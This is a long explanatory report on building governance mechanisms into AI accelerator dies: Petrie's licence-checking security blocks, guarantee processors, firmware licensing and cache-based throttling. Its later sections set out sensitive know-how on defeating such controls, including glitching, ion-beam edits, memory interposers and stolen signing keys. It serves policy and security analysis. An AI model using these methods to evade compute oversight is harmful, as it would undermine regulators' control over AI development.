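# Building governance features into the compute die of AI chips: tamper resistance and limits of coverage

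## What does it mean to build a governance feature into an AI chip's compute die?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Much of the research on governing such chips uses Nvidia's H100 as its example, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres with 80 billion transistors. Developers of the largest models connect many thousands of accelerators and run them for months. Governments that want rules for AI development are interested in these chips because they are physical objects that, unlike data or algorithms, nobody can copy at will, and because few companies make them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point to the dominance of Nvidia in design and the Taiwanese company TSMC in manufacturing. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made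 up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would leave nearly every other electronic product unaffected.

A governance feature is a circuit or firmware function that reports, limits or authorises a chip's use under outside rules, such as a regulator's conditions or the terms of a treaty. Firmware is low-level code that runs on the chip's own controllers and that the maker can update after sale. Chip companies already sell something similar. Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent, keeps certain processor functions locked until the customer buys a licence. A governance feature is harder to secure because the chip's owner has the motive to defeat it and can take the chip apart. That is the main reason to put the feature in the compute die (also called the logic die), the piece of silicon in an accelerator that does the calculations.

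### From specification to data centre

Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei draw up an accelerator's circuit, but most chip designers own no factory because a leading-edge one costs too much. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, quote an estimate of $15–20 billion for a factory built by 2020. In their account of the design process, engineers start from a written specification and describe the circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language, which looks like program code. Synthesis software turns that description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement-and-routing software then assigns each gate a site on a grid and runs the wires through metal layers above the transistors. The output is a layout file, a geometric description of the whole circuit.

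At tape-out, the designer hands over this finished design so that its mask set can be made. The mask set is the set of patterned plates used to print every die of that design. A foundry, such as TSMC or China's SMIC, manufactures the dies to the designer's plans. It builds up the circuit layer by layer on silicon wafers, each of which yields many dies. Trippel and colleagues put the usual turnaround at three months. The dies are then tested and packaged, and the package connects the compute die to its memory and to the circuit board. Server makers mount the boards in racks, and a cloud company or an AI developer installs the racks in a data centre.

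For governance, the important distinction is whether a feature is added before or after tape-out, when the final chip design is sent for manufacturing. A circuit in the layout file is on every die made from that mask set, whereas a component added later must be fitted to each unit. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this to supply-chain theft. A smuggler could divert some accelerators before the factory attaches a separate governance component, but obtaining accelerators without the component would be much harder if it shared the main chip's mask.

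### Who would do the inserting

The chip's designer would build in the feature. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, across the die. He says adding them is standard procedure, since modern designs already include many ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, but he concedes that the scheme needs "nontrivial support" from leading designers and could complicate the physical design. These difficulties probably deserve more weight, because each block would control an operation the chip cannot do without, and the designer would have to find thousands of places across the die where an extra step won't slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that accelerator designs are trade secrets, so an outsider who wants to add to one needs the company's help.

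Companies may not offer that help unprompted. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect that getting licensing into future hardware would take a mandate from a regulator or a treaty. A government can impose a mandate directly on designers in its own territory. It can put pressure on designers elsewhere through the foundries that make their chips. Because foundries manufacture their customers' designs and don't draw the circuits themselves, a participating foundry would turn away accelerator designs that lack the required feature.

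To enforce a requirement for governance features, a foundry has to know what a die is for and who ordered it, and foundries can get this wrong. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. It also describes a US bill that applies the requirement at export instead. As introduced, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act required "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before they could be exported.

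Research on hardware Trojans, malicious circuits that someone at a foundry slips into a customer's design, suggests that the foundry would find it hard to add the circuit itself. The foundry receives a layout without the higher-level description that explains what the shapes do. Anyone adding to it must find empty sites for the new gates, connect those gates to each other, and run a wire to the part of the circuit they want to control. Trippel and colleagues rule out enlarging the die, because the customer would notice. They regard moving existing gates to make room as extremely challenging, since each move forces others and can upset the chip's timing or break manufacturing rules. The remaining option is to work back from the layout to a description in code, add the circuit there and repeat the whole design process. *T-TER* (2019), a paper on defences against Trojans, calls this trivial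 for an attacker with infinite time but infeasible within the deadlines of fabrication contracts.

Small circuits can be added to a finished chip design. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) reports doing this in a working chip, using a function that design tools already provide for changing finished designs. Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts and found that every existing defence against such additions left openings. A foundry acting under a mandate would not need to hide the addition, and could ask for a larger die or more time.

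Even so, this is a much bigger job. The added circuits would need little space, since Petrie estimates that 10,000 of his blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area. But the foundry would have to work out which operations in an unfamiliar design are essential, add a circuit to control each one, and then show that the altered chip still runs correctly at full speed. A foundry probably could not do this without the designer's files and engineers.

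### What the feature would do

Of the governance functions, licensing controls a chip most directly. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on work by Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND, a US research organisation, divide it into three parts: a licence, a meter and a throttling circuit. The licence is a signed permission, limited by time or usage, that the chip checks before it continues working. The meter counts what the chip does, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy used. When the count reaches the licensed amount, the throttling circuit slows or stops the chip until the owner obtains another licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that under the RAND scheme a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its performance.

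O'Gara and colleagues relay the argument that clock cycles are a good single measure for a chip to count, because they are easy to track, relatively hard to falsify, and a fair proxy for the operations in a training run. Counting several quantities would make tampering with any one meter less useful and would let a regulator adjust if the inputs to AI development changed.

A meter can also be used only for reporting. The chip can report through attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity, state or activity. The chip signs with a private key that the chip's owner should be unable to read, and a regulator with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the statement. A developer could use attestation to show how much computation a training run used without handing over the model.

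To attest its location, a chip signs a challenge from a server at a known place and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes such a check as a way to confirm that a chip is not in China. The paper also describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would cap the size of the cluster an owner could use to train a model.

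### Four places to put it

None of these functions belongs by nature to the compute die. Petrie and Aarne compare four kinds of modification to an accelerator, and they differ in how firmly they hold and how soon they could arrive:

- **Compute die.** A circuit here has the best access to the chip's data and is the hardest to interfere with, but each type of accelerator would probably need years of preparation.
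- **Added hardware.** A separate device, such as a replacement network card, could reach accelerators already in service and so arrive sooner, though an attacker can detach it more easily.
- **Firmware.** An update runs on the chip itself and needs no new parts, which makes it quick to deploy, but it rests on whatever security hardware the chip already has.
- **Software.** Programs on the server's main processor are the easiest for outsiders to write and could supply evidence about declared work in the near term, yet they cannot stop the owner from running something else.

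Petrie and Aarne define the first category more broadly, to include the accelerator's circuit board as well as its main chip. The argument from the shared mask applies only to the chip. A separate governance component may be well protected, but someone still has to solder it onto each board.

### Where the idea came from

In an October 2023 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on AI chips, asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models. Chips with such hardware might be exempted from the controls. The request prompted two responses in January 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Their design centred on a single hardened security module on each data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip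 from operating without valid firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. They proposed introducing the protections in stages, starting with firmware updates on exported chips, followed by chips that show evidence of tampering and, in later generations, full tamper-proofing. Kulp and colleagues at RAND published their licensing scheme the same month, along with a proposal to restrict high-speed communication to a fixed set of chips.

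The next proposals moved the checking into a separate processor. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed additions to accelerators under the name flexHEG. A three-part series followed in 2025, and its second part is a technical report by Petrie and Aarne. In flexHEG, an auditable "guarantee processor" observes an accelerator's work and enforces agreed rules, inside an enclosure that guards against physical tampering. It could sit on the main die, on its own chip or in a plug-in device. Petrie's September 2025 design puts the checking back on the die, with thousands of copies of a "security block" in place of the single module.

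### How ready it is

Little of this exists as hardware. In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Export controls and physical inspection are "currently deployable". Software location checks are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no new research. On-chip metering, hardware off-switches and reports certified by a guarantee processor are one category lower, in "requires R&D", which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power draw from outside. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

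The ratings come from Ansari's review of published work, so they don't reflect unpublished work inside chip companies. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. CNAS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that its design would take leading firms 18 months to four years of effort, because current AI chips already contain parts of what it needs. CNAS expected most of the difficulty to lie in making the hardware withstand tampering. Ansari also found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature.

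### Tamper resistance against reach

A governance circuit on the compute die shares silicon and wiring with the rest of the chip, so an owner who wants to remove it must work on the die itself and risks ruining it. Because the circuit is part of the die, it exists only on chips whose designers included it before tape-out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that on-chip features give the fullest view of what a chip computes. They also warn that hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so a faulty feature could mean replacing millions of accelerators. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even if chips refused forbidden work, the parties to an agreement would still have to track down the foundries and perhaps the older computing clusters.

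O'Gara and colleagues find changes to accelerator design less promising than retrofits because, while engineers develop the feature, manufacturers keep adding chips without it to the installed stock (all accelerators in use or in storage, measured by their combined computing power). That preference makes sense for a regulator who needs something within a year or two, but it is less convincing for a treaty that has to hold against a state with its own semiconductor laboratories. Such a state could probably remove a retrofit faster than it could remove a circuit on the die.

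## How would the circuits on the die work?

The most detailed published design for a governance circuit on the compute die is the off-switch that Petrie proposed in September 2025. It has thousands of security blocks, each of which performs a small operation that the chip needs to compute correctly. One block might do some of the chip's additions, and another might route packets of data left or right according to the first bit of their address. A block performs its operation only while it has permission left from an authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of treaty states. Since a fault in one part of the chip spoils the whole computation, an owner without permission would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits.

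### How a block gets permission

When the accelerator powers on, every block's usage allowance is zero and the chip can't do useful work. Each block then goes through the same sequence:

1. The block generates a nonce, a number meant for a single use. In the main design this is a random number of 128 bits, which comes from a loop of logic gates whose output flips back and forth at slightly irregular intervals.
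2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and exports them, and the chip's owner passes them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a private key that never goes near the chip. The result is a licence for that nonce only.
4. The owner returns the licences, and the controller delivers each one to the right block.
5. The block checks the signature against the authoriser's public key, which is part of the printed circuit. If the signature is valid for the nonce that the block issued, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
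6. The allowance falls by one each time the block performs its operation. At zero the block stops, and it stays stopped until another valid licence arrives.

Making a signature requires the private key, but a block needs only the public key to check one, so it holds no secret for an attacker to read out. The rest of the chip doesn't have to be trustworthy either, because if the controller or the owner alters a licence on its way to the block, the signature no longer matches and the allowance doesn't change.

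Because the public key is in the mask set, nobody can write a different one into the block after manufacture, including the authoriser. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen private key, but each new key would mean changing at least one mask.

The nonce stops an owner from using one licence twice, as long as a block never issues a nonce that an earlier licence already covers. Petrie estimates the risk of a match by assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for each block over five years. Those assumptions give 3.65 trillion past licences, but the paper gives 36 trillion, which would need 10,000 blocks per chip. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about 10⁻²⁶, rather than the paper's 10⁻²⁵.

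The error makes no practical difference. Even if all billion blocks generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match would be around two in a billion. The quality of the random numbers matters much more, because a block whose generator repeated nonces would accept old licences. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block.

### Why the chip needs no "off" signal

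An authoriser can stop a chip by no longer signing permission for it to run. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the control that halts a train when the driver lets go. A remote "off" command would be much weaker, because the owner would only have to keep it from reaching the chip, which might be in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A chip with security blocks runs out of permission if its owner keeps messages from reaching it. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, takes the opposite approach, with a tiny circuit that leaves the chip running until an authenticated trigger arrives.

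Because the chips stop by default, a fault can halt lawful users too. If the connection to the authoriser fails, every chip halts once its allowance runs out. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and planning other routes for the messages, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. If the authoriser lost every copy of its private key, the chips would stop permanently.

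NVIDIA says its GPUs have no kill switches and should have none, and it objects to hard-coded, single-point controls. Scattering the blocks removes the single point of control on the chip, but the signing key is still one. Petrie would therefore require several independent parties to sign together.

The allowance counts operations and has no expiry date, so an idle chip keeps it for as long as the power stays on. An owner could therefore accumulate several licences on an idle chip, and the authoriser would have to limit how many it signs. The allowance disappears when the chip loses power, which prevents owners from stockpiling licences on unpowered chips but means that every restart has to wait for new licences. In a large cluster, where machines often fail and restart, the authoriser would need to respond quickly.

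In the main design, the authoriser can't tell which chip a random nonce came from, because a block has no serial number and no secret of its own. An owner with approved chips could therefore submit nonces from a smuggled chip as if they came from an approved one. Limiting the number of licences still gives the authoriser some protection. An owner approved for 1,000 chips gets only enough licences for 1,000 chips, so each licence used on a smuggled chip leaves an approved chip without one. The licences therefore limit the total amount of computation, but the authoriser would need inspections or a separate identity key on each chip to find out where it happens.

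The volume of messages looks manageable. With 1,000 blocks on each chip, issuing two licences a day to a billion blocks would take two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, it would take ten times as many. Each nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip would export 16 kilobytes per round with 1,000 blocks and 160 kilobytes with 10,000. Petrie gives a figure of about 10 kilobytes and expects some concern about leaks, especially from data centres that have no outside connection. That concern is reasonable because an operator can't tell by looking at a random number whether it carries hidden data.

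### How much of the chip the blocks would use

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of a security block. Petrie estimates that it needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at the usual four per gate, and he rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, which gives his figure of 0.5 per cent.

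The gate count comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a processor of 8,958 gates for low-power devices. It handles 163-bit keys, which are weaker than the 256-bit keys now in common use, and a circuit for stronger keys would probably be larger. But even a block twice the size would bring the total to only 1 per cent. The processor is slow, taking 285,000 clock cycles for the main step in checking a signature, and a check normally needs two of these steps. At a modest 100 megahertz, a check would take under six milliseconds, which hardly matters for a licence that lasts half a day.

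Petrie's calculation counts transistors and treats the result as a share of area, leaving out the wiring that would carry nonces and licences across the die. Including that wiring could raise the figure somewhat, though probably not enough to make area the main obstacle. Speed is a harder constraint than area. Petrie would put blocks where signals have time to spare within a clock cycle, and he lets the designer choose which essential operation each block performs.

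Petrie's current projects include building hardware off-switches for accelerators, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page on him.

### Blocks that rest on other assumptions

The main design fails if its random numbers are predictable or if someone breaks its signature algorithm. Petrie sketches three variants that avoid one or both of these risks. He would also put several kinds of block on the same chip so that an attacker who finds one weakness can't unlock all of them.

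A block with a memory does not need random numbers. It creates a new nonce each time by combining its serial number with a count of the licences it has used. Including the serial number is one advantage over the main design. The count is stored in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, so nobody can lower it. Petrie allows 2,000 antifuses per block, which is enough for five years of daily licences (1,825). A chip that restarted often would reach the end of its count early, because each restart wipes the allowance and requires a new licence. The block also depends on an external high-voltage source, and the count would stop rising if an attacker cut off that source.

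A second variant avoids public-key cryptography, because a future quantum computer could break the common algorithms and experts are still reviewing the replacements. The block and the authoriser instead share a secret 256-bit key. To make a licence, the authoriser encrypts the block's random nonce with AES, a standard cipher, and the block checks the result using its own copy of the key. The licence works only for the block with that key. The drawback is that the chip now contains secret keys that an attacker could try to steal, and the authoriser has to store all of them. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, that would be about 320 gigabytes of keys.

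The block can even work without cryptography. Someone at a trusted facility programs 10,000 secret bits into it and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 of the bits at random and the authoriser has to supply their values. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits, so Petrie makes these licences monthly and allows for about 100 in five years. At worst, an eavesdropper would then know 5,000 bits, or half the secret. They would already know half the bits in any new request and have to guess the other 25, which have about 33 million possible combinations. With a delay of one second per attempt, Petrie estimates that an attacker would need about a year.

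That estimate overstates the protection if the attacker can get a fresh request for each attempt, because some requests will happen to cover mostly known bits. Each requested bit has a three-in-four chance of being right, since the attacker knows half of the bits and guesses half of the others correctly. An attempt then succeeds with a probability of (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one or two seconds per attempt, the expected time is three to six weeks. Adding more secret bits is an easy fix. If there were 20,000 and the attacker still knew only the same 5,000, the expected time would be centuries.

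### A processor that can see the workload

A security block counts its own operations, and the count rises the same way whether the chip is training a large model or forecasting the weather. A licence based on this count can therefore limit how much the chip computes, but not what it computes. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe is meant to address this limitation. It would be a small, separate processor on the die, with a published design so that outsiders could examine it without learning the trade secrets in the rest of the chip.

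What it can check depends on its connections:

- **Memory.** Direct access would let it test claims about a model's architecture and take snapshots for an auditor.
- **Instructions.** The programs that the server sends to the accelerator show what kind of work is under way, provided the accelerator runs them faithfully.
- **Network traffic.** Data moving between accelerators shows how many of them are working together. A single accelerator in a huge training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.
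- **Counters and power use.** These say less about the work, but an owner who falsified one source would have to make the others agree with it.

To enforce a rule, the guarantee processor also needs a way to intervene. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", which places it on the route that data and instructions take into the accelerator. There it reads what passes through and can hold it back. This doesn't require the accelerator's internal workings to be trusted or understood in detail.

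The closer the interlock is to the calculating circuits, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if the interlock also encrypted the data, to keep outsiders from reading or changing it, the encryption would take about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power for the memory traffic, 3 per cent for the links to neighbours and 0.5 per cent for the network. Purpose-built encryption circuits might reduce those percentages.

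A developer could declare each operation the accelerator performs, and the processor could recompute only a random sample and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be powerful enough to check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5 per cent of the chip's capacity.

The worked example is a limit on the total computation that goes into a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Counting these operations on one chip is fairly easy. Counting them for a whole model is harder because thousands of chips exchange results, and the total has to include every chip whose work influenced the model.

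In one scheme, each accelerator first powers down to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor then opens a new session with its operation count at zero. When one accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to that data, with the number of operations in each. The receiving accelerator's guarantee processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher number when both list the same session.

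Separate entries for each accelerator prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is very little compared with the data they normally exchange.

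An owner could still try to save a half-trained model, end the session and bring the model back as outside data with no history. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or the system could make outside data wait. If a workload had to stop at 10²⁶ operations and its output had to wait three months before re-entering, an owner trying to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs in sequence and more than two years of waiting. The same wait would apply to harmless data that no auditor had vouched for, which would be a real burden on developers.

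Unlike a fixed circuit, a guarantee processor can receive new rules after the chip is in use. It could accept an update only if a set number of named parties had signed it, so treaty members could agree on a different limit without making new chips. This flexibility requires more software, which leaves more room for mistakes. Ansari points out that one processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of blocks but is also a single point of failure. He adds that nobody has yet published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through the processor.

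The two designs could work together. An authoriser could sign the next round of licences only after receiving evidence from the guarantee processor that the previous work had followed the rules. Petrie also suggests that later versions of the security blocks might accept licences for particular models or approved workloads, though he leaves the design to future work.

### Using what is already on the chip

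Current accelerators already have some of the parts. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, lists counters on the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic to other accelerators and to the server. Nvidia's GPUs also reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for managing the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, some of these run a control system with access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The counters could measure use, and the processors could stop the chip when it reached a limit.

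*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware licensing scheme of this kind that measures usage in clock cycles. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a licence number and grants a number of cycles. Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days on an Nvidia A100 running at 1.41 gigahertz.

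The firmware checks that the licence names the right chip, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used, and that the signature matches the regulator's key. It then records the number, adds the licence's cycles to the allowance and counts down. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Any remaining allowance is lost when the power goes off, as in the later off-switch.

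This scheme ties each licence to a particular chip, which the random nonces of 2025 do not. But the regulator can issue licences in advance, so an owner could stockpile them and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed evidence from each chip that it has used its earlier licences. The security blocks largely avoid this problem because nobody can sign a licence until the block has produced its nonce.

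The chip also needs memory that the owner can't reset, to record which licences have been used. Petrie suggests spare one-time fuses but thinks there might be only tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 bits, each licence would have to cover about 18 days to keep the chip running for five years. If there is no suitable memory, the chip could send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply, which is close to what the security blocks do.

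The work would go quickly because the parts exist. Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. The counters' weakness is that engineers built them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined opponent. He would use existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for checks between states. That division makes sense if a treaty has rules about the content of AI work. If a treaty only requires a way to switch chips off, security blocks would be enough, with much less inspection of what each chip is computing.

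### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

When a licence runs out, the chip could also slow down instead of stopping, as in the RAND scheme. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton (2026) describe circuits that could slow a chip by degrees. Their main concern is an AI system that misbehaves while its user is honest, and they want to slow it down without disabling everything else on the chip. The same circuits could slow a chip whose licence has expired.

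They tested the idea in a simulator that models a GPU cycle by cycle, set up to resemble an A100. The simulated chip ran calculations from three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. Running a language model has two phases, which stress a chip differently. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data.

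The researchers compared ten possible controls and chose four, all in the memory system that supplies the calculating circuits. The table shows how much performance the chip lost when each control cut its resource to one-eighth or made the delay eight times longer. It also gives the number of added flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

| Control | How it works | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
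|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Closes part of the chip's shared cache (its fast local store) to new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | Holds each request to the shared cache for extra cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | Spaces out the cache's replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Local memory ports | Lets fewer sections of each core's own memory respond at once | 63% | 17% | None |

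The four controls need very little hardware. Together they use 26,200 flip-flops, which at roughly two dozen transistors each is about as much circuitry as sixteen of Petrie's security blocks, not counting the simple logic around the flip-flops. The controls are also modest changes to known techniques. Intel's server processors, for example, can already reserve parts of a cache for particular programs.

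A usable throttle would need at least two of the controls, because no single one works well in both prefill and decode. Prefill uses the same data repeatedly, so a smaller cache forces the chip to keep fetching it from slower memory. Decode benefits little from a large cache but slows down with every added delay. If a regulator slowed only one phase, the owner could rearrange the work to look more like the other, for example by handling more requests at once.

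The chip responds quickly to its controls, each of which switches in one cycle. In prefill, performance settles within about 5,000 cycles after a change to the memory ports, 5,000 to 7,000 for cache bandwidth and 80,000 for cache size. Cache size takes longest because data already in the closed part of the cache stays usable until other data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, though the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units. The researchers could not show a settling time for the cache delay in the same way, because its effect builds up towards the end of a calculation.

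Ma and Forzani also tried the controls on six programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, and most slowed down far less than the language models. One physics simulation was an exception because it also relies heavily on local memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. A control that mainly slows AI work would help a regulator restrict that work while a laboratory kept using the same chips for other research.

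A cut of 80 per cent is well short of the RAND scheme's 99 per cent. It leaves a fifth of the chip's speed, which an owner could make up for by using five times as many chips. Combining two controls would usually add little. In most simulated pairs, once one shortage was holding the chip back, a second slowed it only slightly more. A few pairs did reinforce each other, such as a smaller cache with slower main memory.

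These are simulation results, and nobody has built the controls into a real A100. The study also assumes that no one can alter the hardware, even an attacker with the chip in hand, so it offers no evidence on whether the throttle would survive tampering. Ma and Forzani tested the controls only on running finished models, not on training. The cache-size control might work for training too, since training relies on large matrix multiplications much like those in prefill.

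## How hard would a feature on the die be to disable?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working version of a security block or an on-die guarantee processor, so there appear to be no published attacks on either. The case for putting the feature on the die therefore rests on physical arguments and on the record of existing chips that keep keys and security checks on their own silicon. Together they suggest that disabling the feature one chip at a time would be slow and expensive, though a design mistake or a stolen signing key could let an attacker avoid that work.

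### How much protection the die gives

To change a signal, an attacker has to reach the wire that carries it. If a governance component is on the circuit board, a technician with ordinary tools can remove it or feed it false readings. If it is on a small separate die beside the compute die in the package, the attacker has to open the package first but doesn't have to modify the compute die. Petrie and Aarne expect signals that stay within the main chip to be much harder to modify.

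Signals outside the chip can be read cheaply, as a recent attack on server processors shows. Intel and AMD processors offer trusted execution environments, protected areas whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The processor encrypts this data before sending it to separate memory modules. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) read the encrypted traffic in *TEE.fail* with an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and memory. Their interposer cost under $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. They used it to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to prove its identity, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation checks while running GPU workloads with no protection.

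This supports the argument for putting the feature on the die, since the attack exploited traffic outside the processor. But it also means that a circuit on the die can leak a secret if it uses memory outside the chip for its work. The main version of Petrie's security block avoids this because only nonces and licences leave the chip, and neither is secret. A guarantee processor would be at more risk if it kept its working data in ordinary memory.

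Being on the die gives a feature much less protection against glitching, because the attacker doesn't have to reach any particular wire. In a glitching attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example through its supply voltage or with a laser, so that a security check gives the wrong result. Disturbing the voltage can affect even a signal that never leaves the die, because the die gets its power from outside.

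The shared mask set prevents anyone from diverting dies that lack the governance circuit, but this protection is most complete for blocks whose only key is the public one in the mask. Petrie's variants with secret keys also require a trusted facility to write the keys into each die. Dies stolen before that step would stay locked only if the designer had made the block not work without its keys. Open Secura, an open-source hardware project, publishes a threat model for OpenTitan, a root of trust (a small part of a chip on which its other security checks rest). The model lists insider compromise of the key-writing step and misuse of the chip's test and debugging functions as threats.

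The argument that a chip's features are too small to edit is weaker. A focused ion beam is a laboratory tool that cuts and rebuilds wiring on a finished chip. Petrie argues that the most common type, which uses gallium, can't resolve the features on chips from manufacturing generations below about 7 nanometres. But the number in a generation's name is no longer the size of any part of the circuit. The closest wires on such a chip are a few tens of nanometres apart, and those in the upper layers are much wider. Some laboratories also have finer tools that use helium or neon. The study Petrie cites was of the 14-nanometre generation, so it doesn't establish what a well-equipped state laboratory could do to a current accelerator.

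The number of blocks is a better defence. If an attacker can disable a block without harming anything around it 999 times out of 1,000, the chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks on a chip without such harm is about 1 in 22,000. With only 1,000 blocks, the chance is better than one in three. The chance would be about the same with 10,000 blocks if the attacker's failure rate fell to 1 in 10,000 with practice.

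Cost and time also favour the defender. The main adversary Petrie considers is a clandestine project with $1 billion, and he aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget allows $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block if each chip had 10,000 blocks. If disabling a block took ten minutes, one machine would need about 70 days for one chip and 1,900 years for 10,000 chips. The ten minutes is an illustration, as nobody has published a measured figure.

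These calculations assume that the attacker needs the whole chip, but chip companies routinely sell accelerators with some parts switched off. Nvidia's H100, for example, uses at most 132 of the 144 computing units on its die. An attacker who freed half of the units might be content to use only those. To prevent that, the designer could put many of the blocks on routes that all the units share, such as the network that carries data across the die.

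### Attacks that work on every chip

Thousands of identical blocks don't protect against a mistake in their design. If a malformed licence could get past one block, it could get past every block on every chip of that type, and the attacker could spread the method as a file.

AMD's EPYC Milan server processors had a flaw of this kind. Each has a security processor on the die, with a secret seed from which the chip derives the keys for its attestations. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed using software alone and could then forge valid attestations for any firmware version. Because the attack didn't involve editing the die, the difficulty of doing so gave no protection. An attacker would have to run the software on each chip, but that costs very little.

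A physical attack on one chip can also affect others. Chuang and colleagues needed physical access to a machine to extract its key, but they could then use it to sign false reports for other machines. The damage stays on one chip only if that chip holds nothing that can be used elsewhere. The main security block meets this condition because it stores no secret.

The authoriser's private key is much more valuable to an attacker. A thief could use it to license every chip that holds the matching public key, and the authoriser can't change that public key on chips already sold. Petrie would keep the private key in certified hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. He also wants encrypted backups in several places in case someone destroys the original. Each backup is another copy to steal, so requiring several parties to sign together probably matters more than where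 any one of them keeps a key.

The table sets out the main attacks that Petrie considers, how much work each would take to repeat on another chip, and his countermeasures.

| Attack | Work for each further chip | Petrie's countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the block's logic | Almost none | Several different block designs on each chip |
| Workload that avoids the controlled circuits | Almost none | Audit the layout so that several blocks control every route |
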